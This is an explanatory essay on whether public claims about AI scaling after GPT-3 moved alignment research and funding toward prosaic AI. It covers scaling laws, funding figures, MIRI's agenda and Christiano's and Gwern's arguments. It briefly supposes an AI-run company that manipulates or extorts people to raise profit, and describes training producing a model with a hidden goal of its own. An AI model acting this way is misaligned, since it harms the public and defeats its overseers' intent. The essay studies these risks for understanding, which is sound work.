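# Did publicizing AI scaling move alignment researchers and funders toward prosaic AI?

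## The safety field and language models before GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-3, a computer program that continues whatever text a user gives it. GPT-3 was far larger than any earlier program of its kind. Over the following months some writers argued in public that still larger versions might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Saying so could draw money and talent into a race to build such systems. One argument for saying it anyway was that it could help AI alignment, the small research field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people intend. If alignment researchers were preparing for distant and unknown designs, news that AGI might come from existing methods could turn them toward the systems that companies were building. How much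 it could have changed their work depends on what they were working on before GPT-3.

### Language models and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In training, the penalty for each prediction, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 2.3 for one in ten. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss. The training procedure adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text, hundreds of thousands of times. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer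 for each prediction is the next token in it.

Scaling laws describe how that loss falls as the training effort grows. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities (parameters, data and computing power, or "compute") so long as the other two were not the bottleneck. For parameters the fitted formula is L = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on the text and how the software splits it into tokens. Each doubling of N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, whether it starts from a million parameters or a billion. The exponents for data and compute are 0.095 and 0.050. The gains were slow,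 since halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, but they were regular, and the internal layout of the network hardly affected them. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curves at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra compute mostly for bigger networks and only a little for more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, revised that advice, concluding that the amount of text should grow in step with the number of parameters. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treated the reason the loss follows a power law as an open question, and without a settled explanation, forecasts based on the scaling laws are extrapolations from measurements.

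GPT-3 was a long extrapolation of this kind. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion of its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text against GPT-2's 40. By the formula above, a 117-fold increase in parameters lowers the loss by some 30 per cent if data is no constraint, but the formula does not predict what a model with that lower loss can do. GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples. Given two or three English phrases with their French translations and then another English phrase, it would often produce the French, although nobody had adjusted its parameters for translation. Earlier models generally needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task. GPT-3's designers had built in no special mechanism for learning this way. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*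 (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text.

That surprise revived the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when they are trained at a large enough scale. The name is associated with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, which presents the hypothesis as an old idea that only a few neural network pioneers had held. The hypothesis goes well beyond the scaling laws. Someone can accept every curve that Kaplan and colleagues drew and still doubt that lower prediction error eventually amounts to general intelligence, and Gwern conceded that the hypothesis is hard to prove in advance.

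Anyone who did accept it had reason to revise their timelines, meaning their probability estimates for when general or transformative AI will arrive. Timelines affect what is worth doing now. Nanda (2021) writes in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* that the alignment problem is far less urgent if human-level AI is more than 50 years away.

They would also have had to consider whether to keep quiet. An information hazard is true information whose spread can cause harm, and people worried about such hazards well before GPT-3. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. When OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the largest version for fear of abuse and released the model in stages until November. Outside researchers who had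 at least partly reproduced GPT-2 agreed not to publish their copy after people from OpenAI and MIRI talked to them. The community that would later argue over publicity about scaling therefore already had some experience with withholding research.

### Who worked on AI safety, and who paid

In 2014 nearly all explicit AI safety work took place at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two spent $1.75 million that year. It puts the total for the field at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some safety programme. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, helped the field grow by making concern about advanced AI respectable. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, also helped when it began awarding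 research grants from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk.

By the same survey's count, MIRI was the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had joined within the previous few weeks, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. The company figures are rough estimates based on conversations and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher. By that method, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would count for about ten times as much spending, without necessarily doing more work. Several researchers made roughly that move in 2016, so the spending figures exaggerate how fast industry's share of the effort grew.

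Two years later the balance looked different. An informal tally in September 2018 found 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety, most of them with at least a doctorate and an interest in AGI, and another 38 who worked on it part-time. MIRI had about 30 staff in late 2019, not all of them researchers. Even if we count all 30 and ignore the part-timers, MIRI made up less than half of the field. The whole field was tiny compared with the number of people then advancing AI capabilities, which one rough guess put at 10,000. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 400 people in safety for 2022.

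All these counts depend on who is included. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long survey of the period's public work, left out interpretability (the study of how trained networks work internally) and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network err). Its writer thought both were relevant but had not followed them closely. Many people in mainstream machine learning worked on such problems without considering themselves part of an alignment field, and including them would shrink MIRI's share further.

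MIRI had a larger share of the field's spending than of its staff. It spent $3.75 million in 2018 and somewhat under $6 million in 2019, which made it the biggest organisation working only on alignment. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, spent $1.45 million and then $2 million. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that tested ways for people to supervise AI by splitting hard questions into easy ones, spent $500,000 and then $1 million. Google paid for DeepMind's safety team. OpenAI paid for its own with money that came first from Musk and later also from a billion-dollar Microsoft investment. The figures above exclude DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety budgets.

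The outside money easiest to trace came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In August 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about the research (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*). In March 2017 it committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, *OpenAI General Support*, 2017). In July 2017 it promised a leading machine-learning institute $2.4 million over four years for safety research (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017). That October it gave MIRI a larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes as a renewal, and in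 February 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, more than four times what it gave MIRI, is weak evidence of a bet on aligning existing systems. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art, as Good Ventures acknowledged. Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the funding mainly by the partnership it would gain with the laboratory and a board seat from which its director could help oversee safety, more than by anything the money would buy. The grants do show that the field's best-documented funder was already dealing with a laboratory built on machine learning three years before GPT-3. Its support for MIRI was also rising. If Open Philanthropy paid its two later MIRI grants in equal yearly installments, they covered about $2.6 million of MIRI's 2019 spending, so more than half of what MIRI spent that year came from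 other donors or from reserves.

### Theory at MIRI, machine learning elsewhere

MIRI's best-known programme was agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on idealized agents and does not depend on any particular AI design. It looks for cases where the existing theory of rational choice gives no answer or a bad one, and tries to repair the theory. A standard example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. The definition places the agent outside the world it reasons about, so AIXI does not represent its own hardware as part of that world and might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Real AI systems will be part of the world they act on. They may also need to reason about copies of themselves, or build successors and have grounds to trust them.

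The teams at the companies and at CHAI started from machine learning. CHAI's central idea was that a programmer should not have to write down a goal in full, and that the system should be uncertain about what people want and infer it from their behavior. In a 2019 CHAI experiment, an agent that had learned how humans act did better than one that had learned to cooperate only with copies of itself, which showed why a model of people matters. DeepMind researchers looked for rare catastrophic failures in a trained agent by searching through weaker, earlier versions of it, where related failures are easier to find. OpenAI's team worked on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One of its proposals was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the assumption that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Nanda points out that if the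 assumption holds, the judge could get true answers from much cleverer debaters.

This second group fits the idea of prosaic AI. The researcher Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, used that term in 2016 for general AI that people build by extending known machine-learning methods, with no new idea about how intelligence works. So prosaic alignment, the effort to make such systems do what people intend, had a name, several teams and some published experiments before GPT-3.

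The two camps were also less separate than this outline suggests. In May 2016 MIRI added a machine-learning agenda to its theoretical one, as Open Philanthropy recorded at the time. By December one blogger thought MIRI had moved somewhat toward the mainstream view of how AI would reach human level, and OpenAI somewhat toward MIRI's concerns, though he was unsure how far (Bayesian Investor Blog, 2016). In 2019 MIRI was recommending, as an introduction to its own field, a paper it had written with researchers at OpenAI and Oxford. The paper describes how training may produce a network that pursues a goal of its own, one that matched the intended goal only under training conditions. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception.

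### Was the field still planning for a distant AI?

Publicity about scaling could have redirected the safety field only if the field was focused on something else, as it was in 2014. MIRI's agenda that year gave little weight to deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent progress, and Oxford's work was mostly on broad strategy. At the end of 2016, MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent technical project. It is hard to argue that the field was still focused on agent foundations by 2019. Most of the identifiable researchers worked elsewhere, and MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, so outsiders could not tell how much of its own effort still went into agent foundations.

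Working on agent foundations did not require expecting long timelines, though people often run the two together. Some of the support for linking them comes from Open Philanthropy, whose technical advisers agreed that MIRI's agenda was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016). On that view, agent foundations is useful mainly if there is plenty of time or if AI takes a different route. But this was the funder's estimate, and some researchers at MIRI had a reason for the work that did not depend on long timelines. They thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably impossible, that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if AGI came first. A person who believes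 this and then shortens their timelines becomes more alarmed, but may well not change projects. The advisers' judgment also shows that a funder was weighing the chance of transformative AI from deep learning within 20 years as early as 2016.

Much of the machine-learning safety work of 2019 used agents that learn by trial and error in games and small simulated worlds, and very little of it used large language models. Ought was an exception, trying out GPT-2 in place of the people who answered its broken-down questions. If publicity about GPT-3 moved researchers already doing prosaic work, it most likely changed which systems they studied. Agent foundations researchers would have had to switch to a different kind of research, and by then they were a minority with their own argument for not switching.

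## 2016: Christiano's argument for working on prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, published the main argument for prosaic alignment on his blog on 19 November 2016, three and a half years before GPT-3. He argued that prosaic AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he claimed only that existing methods had a more than 10 per cent chance of leading to AGI. If he was right, researchers had grounds to change direction well before anyone publicized scaling, and publicity could strengthen those grounds only by raising their estimate of that chance.

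Christiano's term "prosaic AI" describes how people would build the system, not how capable it would be. He had in mind systems that might surpass humans at most tasks.

### No approach was ready to implement

Christiano expected such a system to come from reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a system by trial and error so that it earns more of a numerical reward. This works when someone can calculate the reward. Profit is easy to calculate, but nobody knew how to express human wishes as a number.

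Christiano illustrated the danger with a company run by software instead of human managers and trained with reinforcement learning to maximize profit. It might make and sell goods more cheaply than its human competitors, but it might also raise its profits by influencing government policy or by extorting and manipulating people. As long as such companies are weak enough for existing laws to control, they probably benefit humanity even if they reinvest everything they earn. He worried about what would happen once they were far more powerful than their shareholders or the police, because no known technique would make them act in the shareholders' interests.

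People could respond by limiting what powerful systems are allowed to do. But anyone who ignored the limits would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake the careful majority. Christiano compared this with controlling nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he was unwilling to accept a significant risk of permanent damage. In a 2018 podcast interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. He then softened the claim, guessing that a third of the problem might remain without competition, because most people want to be richer next year and would deploy AI early anyway.

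In 2016, ideas for alignment were still research projects of unpredictable length. Christiano contrasted them with prosaic AGI itself, for which a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. Nobody knew what code to write for the alignment ideas, and researchers would need further good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. If prosaic AGI had arrived the next day, people would have had to manage without a solution for as long as the research took.

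By the month of GPT-3's release there were more proposals to compare. Hubinger (2020), a research fellow at MIRI, assessed 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with current machine learning, including debate. He judged each on four points:

- whether the training objective matches what people want (outer alignment);
- whether the trained system really pursues that objective (inner alignment);
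- whether developers can train it about as cheaply as a less safe rival (training competitiveness);
- whether the result is as capable as that rival (performance competitiveness).

The last two points bear directly on Christiano's worry about defectors, because people have a reason to abandon a safe design that costs much more or works much worse. Hubinger's paper also shows that not everyone at MIRI ignored prosaic designs.

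### Working without the finished system

Christiano thought researchers could do useful work on aligning prosaic AI before it existed, contrary to a common argument for putting off alignment research until people knew what powerful AI would look like. His alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of what developers would learn while building AGI, such as which optimization method works best. They also wouldn't discover a deep principle that made alignment easier, since prosaic AGI by definition involves no such discovery. He concluded that the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once the system existed. He did grant that having the system might let researchers work several times more efficiently, so his argument is stronger for outlining an approach than for testing one.

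He also wrote that knowing an AI's design in advance would speed up alignment work by at most a factor of 1/(probability of the most likely design). He argued that this limit would hold even if each possible design needed a completely different approach, so that work on one was useless for the others.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and a researcher spends all 100 of her hours on the most likely one. If work on one design is useless for the others, she can expect 50 useful hours on average. Knowing the design in advance would have made all 100 hours useful, doubling the value of her work, which matches 1/0.5 = 2. Any overlap between the designs makes the gain smaller. Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices about architecture, and that there were relatively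 few of those to choose from.

Christiano (2018) republished the essay in *Iterated Amplification*, with other writing on his preferred approach to alignment. A reader then asked whether the formula should use the probability of the least likely design, imagining a group that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities. In the example above, the group would spend 50 hours on the first design, 30 on the second and 20 on the third. If the third turned out to be the real one, only 20 hours would have been useful, and knowing this in advance would have multiplied the useful work by five.

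Christiano answered that he was thinking of the first additional unit of effort, which a person would spend on the most likely design. He agreed that someone who was unlucky might have far less impact than if they had known the design. The reader accepted this for one person but pointed out that a group would cover several designs to reduce its risk, which matters for an argument about a whole field's priorities. The group in the example can expect 38 useful hours out of 100 (0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20), so knowing the design would multiply its expected useful work by about 2.6, which is above Christiano's limit of 2. The group accepts that loss so that some of its work will be useful whichever design is built.

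GPT-3 offers a partial test of how much the unknown details mattered. It was trained to predict text, so Christiano's guess about reinforcement learning did not fit the system that later drew so much attention. But Hubinger's list of approaches for current machine learning included both debate and Christiano's own proposal, so they survived at least as outlines. The 2019 experiments were more vulnerable to the change because so many of them used agents trained by trial and error in games.

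### Probability, timing and the value of an hour

Christiano gave three reasons why prosaic AI deserved so much attention, starting with its probability. He argued that there was no convincing case that prosaic AGI was impossible, and that over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with a lot of computing power and data had done surprisingly well against methods that required their designers to understand thinking. He guessed that a person in 1990, forced to describe concretely how AGI might work, could easily have given 10 to 20 per cent to the possibilities he now called prosaic. Asked specifically what *prosaic* AGI would look like, the same person might have given them 20 to 40 per cent. This is fairly weak support, since Christiano was imagining the 1990 forecaster after seeing which methods had succeeded.

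Christiano also expected the work to be useful even if AGI did not come from prosaic AI, because AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques and share the problems they cause.

His remaining reason was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps 10 times more important if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. He based this on a simple rule of thumb about diminishing returns. If AI comes late, many other people will have worked on the problem, so one more hour today adds little. The factor is 10, for example, if each doubling of total effort brings the same benefit and ten times as much work gets done before a late arrival as before an early one. Christiano also thought that AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon. Together, these points gave the "soon and prosaic" case more weight than its probability alone would suggest.

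The following example, which is not Christiano's own calculation, illustrates how much more. If an hour of relevant work is worth 10 when AGI arrives soon and is prosaic, and 1 otherwise, then the "soon and prosaic" case accounts for 10p / (10p + 1 − p) of the total expected value of alignment work, where p is the probability someone gives to that case. The table also gives this share if work in that case is worth only 3 times as much as in the others.

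| Belief in "soon and prosaic" | Share of total value, work worth 10 times as much | Share of total value, work worth 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 14% |
| 10% | 53% | 25% |
| 15% | 64% | 35% |
| 30% | 81% | 56% |

With the factor of 10, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A researcher who can do only one kind, and picks the more valuable, should switch to prosaic alignment if news about scaling raises her estimate of p from 5 to 15 per cent. If the news raises it from 15 to 30 per cent, her choice should not change. A whole field would split its effort between the two. If each doubling of effort on either kind of work brings the same benefit, the best split matches the percentages in the table. The prosaic share then rises by 30 percentage points for the first change in belief and 17 for the second.

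Publicity about scaling could therefore most influence people who had thought prosaic AGI unlikely or far off, and could change little for anyone who already gave it a 15 per cent chance.

Christiano's "more than 10 per cent" can't be used directly in this table, because it was a minimum for people ever building prosaic AGI, with no date attached. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent, and thought prosaic AGI as likely to arrive within 15 years as later, would give the "soon and prosaic" case only 5 per cent, which is below the balance point. Christiano did believe that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. Five years later, in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would make most human activities much faster within 10 years, 25 per cent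 within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40. Interpolating gives about 15 per cent for 15 years. These estimates postdate GPT-3 and cover AI built by any method, but they suggest that a person could lead the move toward prosaic alignment without expecting AGI soon.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also challenges the factor of 10. It separates the probability of each timeline from the expected impact of work if that timeline is the real one, and questions whether the impact is greater when AI comes soon. The version on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, is titled *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. It grants that the usual points in favor of short timelines are important, but adds that they leave out major considerations on the side of longer ones. It is a rough research note, and its writers were not very confident in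 it. Still, the result depends heavily on this factor. If it is 3 instead of 10, the balance point moves from 9 to 25 per cent, and a researcher who puts the probability at 15 per cent would have no reason to switch.

The example also assumes that work on one case is useless in the other, which Christiano did not believe. If prosaic work kept half its value when AGI turned out to be late or of another kind, the balance point would fall to about 5 per cent, and many more researchers would have had reason to move in 2016. If agent foundations work kept half its value in the "soon and prosaic" case, and prosaic work did not carry over, the balance point would rise to about 17 per cent. Someone sympathetic to MIRI could reasonably expect this, since a better theory of agents might help with any design.

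### MIRI's objection

The example also assumes that alignment is equally tractable in both cases, meaning that an hour of work achieves as much on prosaic AI as on anything else. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, rejected this assumption because they thought prosaic alignment was probably infeasible.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wanted a deeper understanding of intelligence first, for roughly these reasons. When some aspect of reasoning is confusing, the way forward is to work out what procedure could produce it. People who skip this step tend to hide the confusion instead of removing it. For example, engineers who train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true may get good predictions, but they will not have learned how an agent should reason about statements it cannot yet prove. That question is now hidden in the network's parameters. By contrast,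 a person can follow the steps of minimax, the classic method for playing games such as chess, which picks the move that leaves the player best off against the opponent's strongest reply. Designers who understood intelligence in this way could explain why their system acts as it does. Soares found it suspicious to assume, without such an explanation, that the system was aligned.

Even the machine-learning agenda that MIRI had added in May 2016 was not prosaic in Christiano's sense. A MIRI staff member later explained that the agenda rested on the assumption that researchers would need deep new insights into intelligence to align an AGI. MIRI's researchers occasionally returned to the agenda's problems, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to justify a major effort.

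Christiano argued that nobody could reasonably be confident that prosaic alignment was infeasible, because that is a claim about every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of. Showing this, he said, is difficult in the same way as showing that no attacker can break into a computer system. He knew of no argument against prosaic alignment that came near the necessary rigor. Even if the problem proved infeasible, he added, people who worked on it might come to understand much better why.

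He also argued that if aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible, it would be extremely important to establish this. In that case, researchers could not quickly catch up on alignment after someone built prosaic AGI, so preventing a catastrophe would depend on coordination between developers. Strong evidence of infeasibility could change alignment researchers' priorities, and without it mainstream AI researchers probably would not seriously consider a different way of building AI. Christiano acted on this view in 2018, when he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his own preferred approach was doomed. That year he also told 80,000 Hours that he worked on alignment because it was plausibly hard, not because he was confident that it was.

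His reply about confidence is the stronger of the two, as the example shows. If prosaic work achieves only a tenth as much per hour, that cancels the factor of 10, and a researcher should switch only if she thinks the "soon and prosaic" case is more likely than not. But suppose she gives a one-in-four chance that prosaic alignment is as tractable as other work, and expects to achieve nothing if it isn't. She should then switch if she thinks the "soon and prosaic" case is more than about 29 per cent likely. She can therefore switch without agreeing with Christiano that the problem is solvable, as long as she doubts MIRI's view enough and thinks prosaic AGI is fairly likely to come soon.

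The hope of proving that alignment is infeasible is harder to defend. One participant in the debate, who was more pessimistic than either side, thought that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all the systems people could in principle build. If so, nobody will find a fundamental reason why they are impossible. Building them might still take much more time and money than building unaligned ones, for many messy reasons. That could be just as dangerous, but it would not provide the clear negative result that Christiano hoped would persuade other researchers.

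MIRI later made a more specific criticism of Christiano's preferred approach, iterated amplification. In this approach, a person begins by training an AI weaker than themselves. As the AI improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, so that together they remain smarter than the AI they are training. The hope is that each step preserves alignment. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned as a whole. He compared the mistake with an argument by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who speaks only English answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, and argued that the whole arrangement does not understand Chinese because the person does not. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to agree that a whole does not automatically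 share the properties of its parts, so the dispute was over which additional assumption would make amplification work, and whether it was plausible.

GPT-3 gave people a reason to think prosaic AGI more likely, but it was not evidence that anyone could align such a system, and some researchers later cited this kind of doubt as a reason for not changing direction. In *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, an online discussion that followed GPT-3's release, one participant who was more optimistic than MIRI said that people at MIRI revealed little about their views, which left him responding to a caricature. Another put the chance that transformative AI would be prosaic at 80 per cent, because GPT-3 had made it almost certain that developers would take the approach as far as it could go. But he was completely unsure about timelines, and the value of switching depends on both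 how likely prosaic AI is and how soon it would arrive.

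## Mid-2020: why Gwern wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis"

*The Scaling Hypothesis* was the best-known public attempt in 2020 to persuade people that general AI built with existing methods was likelier and nearer than they thought. Gwern Branwen, who wrote it, did not work for an AI lab. He wrote about statistics, genetics, psychology and AI, and lived on about $12,000 a year, partly from readers' donations.

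### Why better prediction might amount to intelligence

Gwern was somewhat surprised that GPT-3's loss stayed close to the forecast from OpenAI's scaling laws. He knew those laws, but several large models from other companies had made him suspect that the curves were starting to bend, and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size, and he concluded from its results that models with trillions of parameters were feasible and worth building, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million each. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars.

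He also tried to measure the improvement. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, nearly half as much, and calculated that a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 would have a loss of 1.24. The first figure seems to be in different units from the other two. He got it by taking a base-2 logarithm, while OpenAI's scaling formula, which gave him the others, uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by 25 per cent, and the 1,000-fold increase in compute would reduce it by another 28 per cent. The correction helps his case, because that reduction would be about as large as the one that had just produced GPT-3's new abilities.

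The rest of the argument is about what a model must learn to predict text better. Gwern described the stages using rough error figures, in bits per character, from small models that predict one character at a time. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about 5, and learning words lowers it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People's error is roughly 0.7 bits.

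The later gains look tiny but require much more understanding. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman named Janelle eating ice cream. If it knows nothing about names and gender, that choice adds one bit to its prediction error. Over a sentence of about 70 characters, this is about 0.014 bits per character, which barely changes the average, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern argued that the errors left after the easy gains are of this kind, including errors about cause and effect, characters' motives and the logic of an argument. A model that predicted text as well as a person in every case would have to understand all of these.

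Gwern also explained why size should push a model toward understanding. A network learning arithmetic can lower its error quickly by memorizing sums, which is easier than working out how to add. But GPT-3's training text contained far more sums than a network could store, so at some point learning a general method for adding becomes easier than memorizing. He found the same pattern in game-playing agents. Those trained on a few hundred levels of a video game did worse on new levels, while those trained on thousands began to do well on them.

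This argument shows at most that perfect prediction requires understanding, not that training will achieve it, and Gwern admitted that it had long struck him as a magic trick. The necessary text might not exist, the gains might require impossibly large models, or abstract reasoning might need a different design. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, cost only a few million dollars, and showed no slowing in the scaling trend. That is good evidence against the most pessimistic possibilities, but it leaves open how far the trend continues. Gwern wrote that he did not know what a model with a still lower loss would be able to do, and that as far as he could tell nobody else did either.

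### Whom Gwern was addressing

*The Scaling Hypothesis* began as part of a monthly newsletter, and Gwern has been editing it ever since. One bibliography dates it to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but much of the present text was written later.

| Passage | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter commentary on GPT-3 | By 3 June 2020 | A reader linked to it in his diary that day |
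| Forecast that few organizations would change course | Mid-2020 or later | Mentions public access to GPT-3 |
| Explanation of why rival laboratories had not built a GPT-3 | July to August 2020 | Began as an online comment; Gwern mentions that a quarter of a year has passed |
| Remark that no model has come near GPT-3 | 26 October 2020 | Dated in the text |
| Footnote on researchers' refusal to make specific predictions | December 2020 | Dated in the text |
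| Appendix on AI agents | 2022 or later | Mentions SayCan, a Google robotics project of 2022 |
| Note that an arms race did roughly follow | 19 October 2025 | Dated in the text |

Gwern sent his original GPT-3 commentary to a general readership in *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020). The mailing list had just reached 5,000 subscribers, and the same issue included links about honeybee genetics, Amish mask-making and a Canadian counterfeiter, as well as a list of music. He later moved the commentary into "The Scaling Hypothesis" and left only a pointer on the newsletter page, so the wording that alarmed that diarist may differ from the text people read today.

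In the essay, Gwern criticized AI researchers who dismissed scaling and experts who assured the public that AGI was remote. He wrote that researchers had no coherent model of progress behind their forecasts and had not learned from their failed predictions. He called their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because they would say the same things in public whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He compared their tone with official reassurances about the coronavirus in early 2020 and with a 1940 magazine article that told readers to stop worrying about an atomic bomb.

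He also asked anyone still certain that AGI would not come within a few decades whether they had made written predictions of abilities like GPT-3's, and what specific result would change their minds. He reminded them that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI, a phrase from a 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that no single event would make it socially acceptable to start worrying.

Experts' calm is evidence about a hypothesis only if they are more likely, or less likely, to be calm when it is true than when it is false. Gwern claimed that there was no such difference. He supported this by pointing out that respected people had predicted failure for deep learning in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that few of them had since admitted a mistake. This record shows that they were unreliable, but a poor forecaster's opinion can still carry some information. Gwern himself had for years followed the forecasts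 of an AI researcher, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, although Legg expected computing power to produce AGI.

The argument could have affected safety researchers even though it was aimed at other people. In the earlier example based on Christiano's figures, a researcher should switch to prosaic alignment once she puts the chance that AGI will be both soon and prosaic above about 9 per cent. Suppose she would estimate 15 per cent from her own reasoning, but thinks experts are three times as likely to sound calm if AGI will not be both soon and prosaic. Counting their calm as evidence lowers her estimate to about 6 per cent, so she does not switch. If Gwern persuades her that their calm is not evidence, her estimate returns to 15 per cent and she has a reason to switch. But Gwern did not mention this possible effect as a purpose of the essay, and he did not ask safety researchers to work on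 something else in anything he added to the text or footnotes in 2020.

### "Someone was wrong on the Internet"

Gwern wrote at the time that the announcement of GPT-3 seemed to have attracted almost no attention, so he would go into more depth than usual.

nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who wrote often about language models, called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" in a post from late May. Gwern would not have disputed the description, but he found it remarkable that the design was simple and already dated. If new abilities came from size alone, the paper's lack of new ideas was no reason to dismiss it. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he recalled a consensus that GPT-3 was a disappointing paper and a colossal waste, because its benchmark scores were only moderately better than those of the far smaller GPT-2.

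Gwern Branwen gave his fullest account of his motive four years after the essay, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the transcript of an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster. In the mid-2000s he had read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough. He thought it was magical thinking to suppose that buying computers would produce the right algorithms. Years of reading about ever larger networks weakened his doubts, and he regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test, because a model that much bigger should have been unimpressive if scaling was an illusion. When he saw the chart of how well it learned from examples, he decided that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right.

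Then he looked at Twitter, where people were saying that GPT-3 showed how badly scaling worked, since it did not even set records on standard tests. This "made me so angry I had to write all this up", he told Patel.

This is a recollection, and people often remember their motives as simpler than they were, but the 2020 text supports it. In the essay, Gwern called the complaint about records a lawyerly search for ways scaling might not work, and much of the essay is angry. In the interview, he told Patel that he had followed Legg's forecasts partly because of his interest in AI risk, but he did not say that he had written the essay to inform the people working on AI risk.

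About five years after publishing "The Scaling Hypothesis", in an online argument about whether writers should worry about how they make readers feel, Gwern said he would never have written the essay if he had worried too much about that. He added that something was wrong with anyone who could read it and not feel bad, and that he regularly felt bad about it himself. He did not explain what readers should feel bad about. The most natural reading is the prospect of AGI, though he may also have meant having been as wrong as the experts he attacked.

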